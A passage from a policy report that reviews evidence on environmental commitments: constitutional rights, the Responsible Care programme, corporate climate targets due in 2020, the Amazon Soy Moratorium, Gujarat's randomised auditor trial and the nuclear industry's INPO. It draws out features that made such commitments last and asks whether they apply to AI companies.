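| Track and disclose the emissions of each project | The department assesses proposed projects for emissions and gives extra credit to those with cycling, walking or transit |
| Set up a youth council | The first members completed their term in 2026 |
| Build a $40 million network of car chargers | The 2025 plan includes new chargers |

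The reports on project scoring and the youth council come from *One Year Later* and *Two Years Later*, both by Our Children's Trust. The law firm represented the plaintiffs, so it has a reason to present the settlement as a success. The completed steps are mostly plans and procedures. Legal Planet's *The Hawai'i Youth Climate Settlement* (2024) observed at the time that the state had agreed to make a plan but had put off deciding how strict it would be, and that Hawaii had kept expanding freeways despite earlier climate goals. Whether the state meets its first five-year emissions target will be a better test of the settlement.

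Hawaii has still gone further than Montana, probably because its government was willing. The governor promoted the settlement, and the Hawaiʻi Department of Transportation negotiated its own duties, as the New Zealand government did for the Whanganui River. But state law already set climate goals. The department's *Energy Security and Waste Reduction Plan* (2025) is meant to satisfy state statutes as well as the settlement, so some of this work might have happened without the lawsuit.

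### The right as a shield

People who value environmental rights can accept most of what Ziaja found. For many of them, the point of such a right is to let a court stop the government from doing harm, which can work even if no official has read the text. Amber Polk, a legal scholar Ziaja cites, argues that environmental rights work best as negative rights, meaning limits on what the government may do. *Held* is a good example, because the court struck down the legislature's ban on agencies considering greenhouse gases. John Dernbach, another scholar Ziaja cites, thinks environmental rights also strengthen the position of governments that want to protect the environment and give citizens grounds to sue.

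Ziaja's interviews are weak evidence against this view. They took place before the *Held* trial, and the Montana interviewees worked on water. The case affected air permits and greenhouse gas reviews, which the Department of Environmental Quality handles. The department's officials have since had to write guidance because of the ruling and may now be much more aware of the right. Agency lawyers in both states told Ziaja that court decisions determine how their agencies interpret the constitution. The study's title is therefore too broad. The interviews support only the conclusion that the right had little direct influence on the daily work of these water and fisheries officials in 2022.

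The events in Montana since *Held* are a better argument against relying on the shield alone. A court can strike down a ban on studying emissions much more easily than make an unwilling state reduce them. Somebody also has to use the shield, which took 27 years in Montana and 32 in Hawaii.

Dernbach worked as a young lawyer at Pennsylvania's environmental agency in the early 1980s. Posters of the state's constitutional environmental right hung in the office, but people who sued under it hardly ever won. Reading the words every day led him to write a series of articles on what they could mean in law, and the state's highest court cited his work when it finally gave the right legal force.

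## Company pledges compared with what companies did

Company pledges are easier to evaluate than constitutions in one respect, because companies that sign can be compared with similar companies that don't. The selection problem remains, since companies choose whether to sign. The evidence is unusually good on a safety programme in the US chemical industry, corporate climate targets that fell due in 2020, and a promise by soy traders not to buy from newly cleared land in the Amazon.

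### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

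The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but it did not specify pollution levels. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could satisfy the duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year and submitted results signed by their chief executives. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

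King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which US plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

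The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly on this score, by 0.045 points a year, which is small given the standard deviation of 0.8 across firms. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The results therefore give no sign that the programme helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

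Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. From 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox raise the possibility that Responsible Care made critics look harder at the companies outside it. If so, the programme also affected non-members, and comparing them with members would understate what it achieved.

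### Joining for the reputation

A company can join a voluntary programme for the reputation and skip the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has less reason to prevent it. The companies that pollute most may also have the most to gain from joining, which economists call adverse selection. Members may then make less effort after joining, which is called moral hazard.

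King and Lenox compare the programme to a "smoke screen". Without it, each company would have responded to criticism in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Once all the members adopted the same code, they looked alike. A member that had an accident could also cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

Free riders could ruin a voluntary programme. Suppose, using invented figures, that membership brings a company $3 million a year in goodwill and that following the practices properly costs $2 million. An honest member gains $1 million, while a free rider gains the full $3 million. As free riders accumulate and the public notices, the goodwill drops to $1.5 million. An honest member then loses $500,000 a year and has a reason to quit or stop following the practices, while a free rider still gains $1.5 million.

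Responsible Care did not unravel in this way. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990, and no sign that clean ones were leaving. Perhaps the public never noticed how members were doing, since measuring this took ten years of plant-level data. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. This was much of what the industry had wanted, but it would happen whether members had become safer or had only persuaded people that they had.

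### Allowing for who joins

If dirty companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, a simple comparison of members with non-members will make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), used instrumental variables to address this, as Jeffords and Minkler did to study constitutions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's instruments relied on the fact that companies join Responsible Care as a whole, while each plant pollutes on its own. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Joining would then cost Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The circumstances of a company's other plants could therefore be used to predict whether a given plant would be in the programme.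 As another predictor, they used membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, when companies joined for lobbying and other services.

Among 3,278 plants followed from 1988 to 2001, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

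The method fails if pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana by some other route. If Dow copies its cleaner equipment from one plant to the other, the programme will look better than it is, and its true effect will be worse than the estimate. But if Dow moves its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the method will wrongly attribute that pollution to the programme. The size of the effect also seems fragile, though none of the estimates shows a substantial benefit. An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants and a measure of air pollution per employee, found no clear average effect, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase.

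The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

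Members may have cared more about preventing accidents than about cutting routine emissions. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its workers and gets the whole industry into the news. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company, few of whom can tell which plant is responsible. If so, the programme worked where members already had a strong reason to act and could use one another's advice.

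### What outside certification changed

From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor, the obvious remedy for free riding. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a piece for the Tuck School of Business, King lists impartial evaluation among the features successful programmes share. He also cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

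Later studies suggest that credit was premature. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change elsewhere in the industry. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

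Setting aside who pays the auditor, the most likely reason is that a company can pass the audit without reaching any particular level of emissions. It needs only a working system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress towards them, so a member with an excellent system will pass even if its plant pollutes heavily.

### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 percent from the 2013 level. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target. Finnair had two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

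Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Climate Change*, examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020, using data the companies had given to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental disclosures. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that 633 of the companies met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 companies' targets "disappeared", meaning that the company stopped reporting progress or moved the goal into the future.

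The companies that stopped reporting on their targets were probably doing worse than those that reported. The researchers could determine the outcome of 117 of the vanished targets, all for absolute emissions, and 63 percent of these would have been missed. If that rate applied to all 320, about 290 companies would have failed in total, including those that admitted it. That is more than three times the number that admitted failure. The real total may be lower, because many of the other targets were probably like Finnair's, which measured emissions relative to output and so allowed a growing company to emit more.

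A search of two business news databases found coverage of missed targets for only three of the 88 companies that had disclosed them. Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, reports that on average these companies saw no change in their share price, press coverage, shareholder resolutions or ratings for environmental and social performance. But announcing targets did bring companies more favourable media coverage, according to CarbonCopy's *About 40% firms fail or disappear after announcing emissions reduction targets*. The research group NewClimate Institute complains in an opinion piece, *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account*, that the system "rewards ambition over action".

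For these companies, the chance of detection, p, and the loss of reputation, R, were both close to zero in the inequality c ≤ p(F + R) + V. The study can't fully separate the two. Compulsory reporting would help if investors didn't know about the missed targets, but it would do little if they knew and didn't care.

The figure of 633 targets met is also hard to interpret. The study did not compare companies with and without targets, so it cannot rule out that some promised only what they were going to do anyway. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, many businesses produced and emitted less, so some probably met their targets by accident, as the former Soviet states did with their environmental treaties.

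Few companies have openly abandoned their climate goals. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that rollbacks were the exception and that the number of net-zero targets was still growing despite a political backlash. This is only mildly encouraging, because a company has little reason to renounce a target publicly if it can let the target lapse unnoticed.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006, soy was a major cause of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, and nearly a third of its expansion there came from directly clearing forest. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) recount in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* that a Greenpeace campaign had brought large buyers, especially in Europe, close to a boycott. Soy traders responded with the Soy Moratorium. Under its lasting terms, they agreed not to buy or finance soy from Amazon land cleared after July 2008.

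*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) explains why the moratorium worked. The traders who joined bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy, so a farmer who broke the rules had few other customers. Satellite images showed which farms had lost forest, and a working group that included traders and environmental organisations applied one set of rules to all the farms. The rules covered whole properties, so a farmer could not sell soy from old fields to a member and soy from newly cleared ones to somebody else.

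The moratorium also permanently barred land cleared after the cut-off from supplying the main traders. By contrast, an owner who clears more than Brazil's Forest Code allows on private land can often return to compliance later. The permanent ban mattered even to speculators who had never grown soy, because they often clear forest in the hope of selling the land to a soy farmer.

Direct clearing of forest for soy fell to nearly zero. Over its first ten years, the moratorium reduced deforestation in the areas at risk from soy by an estimated 35 percent, or 1.8 million hectares. The area planted with soy in the Amazon still more than tripled, because farmers had plenty of old pasture and other cleared land to use. Some of the clearing may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon, so the benefit to Brazil as a whole was probably smaller.

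WWF-Switzerland funded this analysis, and WWF-Brazil belonged to the working group, so the researchers had ties to the moratorium's defenders. The 35 percent figure comes from an earlier study in *Nature Food*, and some of that study's researchers also worked on the 2026 article.

#### How it ended

The farmers objected that private companies were forbidding what the law allowed, since Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of their land. In December 2024 Aprosoja, the largest soy farmers' lobby, started an antitrust case, arguing that traders who jointly refuse to buy are acting as a cartel. In August 2025 the antitrust agency ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium, and a federal court then blocked the order, as Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025) reports. The traders' association, Abiove, welcomed the court's decision.

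Mato Grosso, a leading soy state, passed a law denying tax incentives to companies whose environmental standards went beyond legal requirements. Abiove then announced its withdrawal from the Soy Moratorium on 5 January 2026, and with it Bunge, Cargill, Amaggi and other large traders gave up their commitments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Abiove said that the agreement had "fulfilled its historic role". Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed laws similar to Mato Grosso's, and Valor International reported that bills were pending in Pará and Goiás.

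On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but upheld the state laws, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The court also ordered an end to the antitrust proceedings. By then every trader bound by the agreement had left it, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*. A lawyer for Greenpeace Brazil, quoted in The Mining Journal, called the ruling an "apparent contradiction". The moratorium is therefore lawful but no longer operating, and a trader that tried to revive it could lose tax incentives in four states.

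Rausch and colleagues predict that its end will cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. Rajão and colleagues estimate that 13 million hectares of forest are at risk, though most of it may survive. They wrote in March, before the Supreme Court's ruling.

The companies dropped this pledge because state governments made it more expensive for all of them to keep, not because a rival had broken it or customers had stopped caring. Farmers seem to have lost little from the moratorium. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in markets under the agreement and in nearby markets outside it. Soy farms in the Amazon had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear, less than 1 percent of the area under soy. People hoping to profit from clearing new land probably had more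 to lose. An organised lobby supported them, and the forest's defenders had less influence in the state legislatures.

### Who checked, what a breach cost, who could leave

| | Responsible Care, before 2005 | Climate targets due in 2020 | Soy Moratorium, to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | Each company reported its own progress, or stopped reporting | A joint working group, using satellite images |
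| Cost of a breach | Possible expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Almost nothing, on average | Farmers lost most of their buyers; traders risked a boycott |
| Who could leave | Any company, by giving up its place in the trade association | Any company, at any time | Any trader, but its customers would notice |
| Measured result | Fewer accidents; no reduction in pollution | 61 percent met, 8 percent missed, 31 percent disappeared | About 35 percent less deforestation in areas at risk |

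The table leaves out an important difference in who had to change their behaviour. Chemical companies and companies with climate targets had promised to restrain themselves, while the soy traders had promised to restrain their suppliers. The traders could refuse one farmer's crop and buy another's, so keeping the promise cost them little until the states intervened. This made the moratorium much easier to enforce than a promise of self-restraint, but it also created a large group of people who had never agreed to it and wanted it ended.

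Antitrust law caused trouble for both industries. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far a trade association can punish members for breaking a collective agreement, which helps explain why the chemical industry's association was lenient. The soy traders did impose a real penalty, and the antitrust agency investigated them for it. Competing companies that want to enforce a shared promise may therefore need the government's permission, or at least its tolerance.

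### The case for voluntary programmes

Comparing members with non-members can miss some of a programme's benefits. Responsible Care held workshops where companies exchanged methods, and its codes told members to check their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. If non-members learned to pollute less this way, the programme would have looked less effective than it was. There is some evidence that practices spread this way. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash found in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* that Responsible Care spread between countries partly through trade, because importing companies that had joined came under pressure to demand similar standards from their foreign suppliers. But this is evidence only that more companies adopted the programme, and a programme that does not reduce pollution in the United States may not reduce it elsewhere.

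Voluntary programmes may also help governments introduce rules, by showing that a practice is affordable and giving officials a text to copy. In 1988, government rules covered 13 percent of the activities that made up Responsible Care, and by 2002 they covered 75 percent (Phillips 2006). The programme may have made those rules easier to pass. Alternatively, legislators may have been responding to the Bhopal disaster, as the industry was, and might have acted sooner if the industry had not offered a pledge to avoid legislation.

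The moratorium more plausibly helped the law. Most of the clearing it penalised was also illegal, so it removed much of the profit from breaking the Forest Code when public enforcement was weak. A 2023 Brazilian decree allows the environment ministry to publish a list of farms with no deforestation since 2008, the moratorium's cut-off year. Rausch and colleagues suggest basing a replacement for the moratorium on that list, with the government checking compliance. Traders would still have to refuse soy from farms not on the list, and they could lose their tax incentives for doing so under the state laws that the Supreme Court upheld.

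## A randomised trial of who pays the auditor

Outside certification made no measurable difference to Responsible Care. One weakness of such audits is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing this would make auditors more honest and factories cleaner. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants under new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

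### The old system

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each highly polluting plant had to hire a certified audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

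Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800, but plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who had agreed the results in advance could save money by not taking samples. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to get the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

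### Four changes

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that volunteered. Plants no longer chose their auditors, so they could not replace one who reported bad news.

The plants also stopped paying their auditors. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool the researchers had raised for the study, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

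Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's by the pollutant's standard deviation, so that they could average across pollutants. For sulphur dioxide, one standard deviation was 108 parts per million, so an auditor who reported 38 where the college measured 92 would be half a standard deviation too low. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

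### Readings just under the limit

To detect false reports under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. The clearest evidence concerns particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the old rules, the readings were distributed as follows:

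| Who measured | Below 75% of the limit | 75–100% of the limit | Above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| Colleges | 22% | 19% | 59% |

Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 112.5 and 150 milligrams, compared with fewer than a fifth of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very low readings, so auditors were apparently reporting that even some very clean plants only just met the limit. An auditor can invent a figure just under the limit without measuring anything, and such a figure is unlikely to attract attention.

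Part of the gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the college was, and could have run their filters properly on audit days. But this would not make clean plants look dirtier than they were. Plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and the gap there was much smaller.

The new rules did not end the misreporting. Auditors still put 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, the paper's estimates imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

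| | According to colleges | According to auditors | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 percent. The drop does not seem to be the result of better auditors volunteering for the new system, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and these firms reported more violations at the plants they had not chosen. When the researchers compared each firm with itself and also allowed for the colleges' readings, the improvement was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because they had far fewer readings.

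### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. A drop of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. But the average reading at these plants was 191, so a typical plant could make that cut and remain far above the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so an inspector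 who looked only at compliance would have missed most of the improvement.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator was far more likely to punish large violations severely. It threatened closure or disconnected the power in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put the worst polluters at serious risk of these penalties, but not plants slightly over the limit.

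The average effect depends heavily on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations and high readings for other pollutants. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

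### What the trial leaves open

The trial assigned plants to the new rules by lottery, so it is strong evidence that the four changes together caused more honest reporting and less pollution. It can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all four.

Two comparisons suggest that pay for accuracy and rechecks each made auditors more accurate, but neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, after allowing for existing trends. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules where a college had recently rechecked their work, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

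The trial also can't show whether honest audits would reduce pollution without a regulator willing to act on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Later research in Surat suggests that better information is not enough to reduce pollution. In a pilot described by the research institute EPIC India, 373 plants received devices that sent readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator in real time, and a lottery decided which plants got them first. IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports that the devices had no effect on emissions in the short term.

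Researchers then randomly selected half of a group of plants with these devices to join an emissions market, which put a price on pollution. Those plants cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent relative to the rest, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's researchers belong. Both groups had the same monitoring, so the difference came from putting a price on the measured pollution.

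Another limitation is that roughly 30 percent of plants filed no audit report in a given year, under either set of rules. Some said they were exempt, and others had closed or risked a penalty. Improving the reports does not help much if the worst polluters can avoid filing one. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

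### More inspections, chosen at random

The researchers ran a second experiment with the same regulator at the same time, on the government's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

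The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When it decided which plants to inspect, the regulator visited half of them less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers modelled its behaviour using the experimental data and estimated that the inspections it targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

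The two experiments' results are compatible because they randomised different things. Assigning auditors at random helped because it stopped plants from picking a friendly one, but inspecting plants at random wasted visits on those that were not badly over the limit. The regulator still had poor information about which plants were polluting, and in the model, better monitoring would reduce emissions. More honest audits could supply some of that information and so make the regulator's discretion more useful.

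### Later use and related evidence

Gujarat adopted a version of the reform in January 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the new scheme assigned auditors at random, fixed their fees in advance and had academic experts recheck their work. 3ie does not mention a bonus for accuracy. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also describes the changes as part of what the trial tested. Since March 2015 a computer system has assigned the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. The plants pay a fixed fee.

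India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 reports from the scheme for 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution, found that some of the auditors' air sample results did not match those from the regulator's inspections or the continuous monitors. Only six reports included an assessment of the total amount a plant emitted, and the calculation was wrong in five of them. The regulator did not ask the auditors for the missing data.

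CAG's review does not show whether the false reporting returned. It covered only 26 reports, mostly from heavy industries such as power and cement, and nobody took new measurements to check them against. But it suggests that the regulator had become less able to use good audits. The state government abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of pollution permits the regulator oversaw under three main sets of rules more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only about a quarter.

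The national government has since copied part of the idea. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. They provide for an agency to monitor auditors' performance but don't specify repeat measurements. One provision also lets companies assign audits themselves, so companies could again choose their own auditors unless the random assignment requirement covers those audits too. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

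The closest thing to a replication comes from local government in Italy, which in 2011 began replacing auditors appointed by mayors with randomly assigned ones. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares municipalities that the change reached at different times. Budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, especially where mayors were most likely to have had influence over their auditors. The timing of the reform was not random, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat trial. But it is more informative about assignment, because the reform mainly changed who chose the auditor.

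### Conditions for a credible audit

The organisation under audit should not choose its auditor. If it does, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor more work, even if somebody occasionally rechecks the results. The same problem could affect the auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire. Random assignment has a drawback where the work is complicated, because a new auditor may take months to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Vannutelli also found that random assignment worked better when the auditors had more expertise, so the pool needs to contain competent auditors.

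The company can still bear the cost, as it does in Gujarat's revised scheme, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The fee must also be high enough to pay for the work, because even an auditor with no ties to a plant may invent the readings if taking them would mean losing money.

Better pay alone would probably not have changed much in Gujarat, because auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. Somebody independent also has to repeat part of the work without warning, and auditors have to lose future work or income if their readings fail that check. This is possible only if the audit produces something another person can check. A second team can remeasure the soot from a chimney much more easily than it can recheck an auditor's opinion that a company has a good safety culture.

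The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. In the trial, it went to the plant and the regulator. That was enough to worry the worst polluters, because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Where the regulator is short of staff, publishing the reports would let residents, journalists and courts use them. But Gujarat's audit reports were not public when CAG examined them, and the 2025 national rules make it professional misconduct for an auditor to disclose confidential information about a project without authorisation.

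## Which features made commitments last, and whether they carry over to AI companies

Honest audits helped in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the worst polluters. Other commitments also held up better when several safeguards worked together. The evidence so far points to six:

- The text gives a specific duty to a named party, so everyone can tell who must do what, and by when.
- Whoever checks the work is independent of the promiser, which above all means that the promiser did not choose them.
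- A breach costs the promiser something, such as a permit, a customer or a fine.
- An organised group wants the promise kept, and has the standing and money to complain if it isn't.
- The body responsible for carrying out the promise has its own budget and the legal powers it needs.
- The promiser cannot rewrite the text alone.

This list comes from cases whose results were already known. The more successful ones, such as the Soy Moratorium, had several of these features, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Only independent checking has support from a randomised trial, and that trial also changed the auditors' pay.

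### Where the evidence conflicts

The sources disagree most about penalties. The treaty statistics support enforcement, while interviews and case studies describe communities that won real concessions with an unenforced text. Both can be right if such concessions are too local to affect national averages.

Assessments of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, also vary with the kind of evidence used. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, attributed the programme's "success" to peer pressure among executives, but plant-level data showed no reduction in pollution. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King calls the programme a financial success because it helped protect share prices, but worries that such schemes may gain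 "undue credence with stakeholders and regulators". The plant-level data should carry the most weight, because the programme's reputation could have influenced both executives and investors.

Some features help with compliance more than with outcomes. Specific orders are easier to obey, but officials can obey an order to hold a training day without protecting any forest. A text that is hard to change may last for decades without anyone using it, as Montana's environmental right did. Some revision is also desirable. King's summary for the Tuck School of Business lists forums for negotiating new rules among the features of effective programmes, and a programme can have such forums while still preventing one company from changing the rules by itself.

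Two schemes outside the environmental field further test these features. Both are well known as successes, so they can show how the features work together but not how often the features work.

### The nuclear industry's institute

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict regulation and told the industry to police itself as well. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the changes that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' motive, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

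The National Commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, a team of about 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. Some were on loan from other electricity companies, but none came from the company under inspection. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

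The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. Nuclear plant owners insure their property through a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. It charged less for sites with better grades. It also required owners to remain active in INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and no company had ever left INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backed up INPO's peer pressure. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had failed for years before the NRC acted, although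 INPO's criticism helped remove the executives.

INPO still has most of the six features. It reports in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that it has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It can suspend a member, and if it learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out. It is weakest on independence because its board consists mainly of the chief executives of the companies it inspects.

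#### How much credit it deserves

The industry's record improved. By about 2010, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the National Commission reports that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. But the government had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there was no group of American nuclear companies outside INPO to compare with its members.

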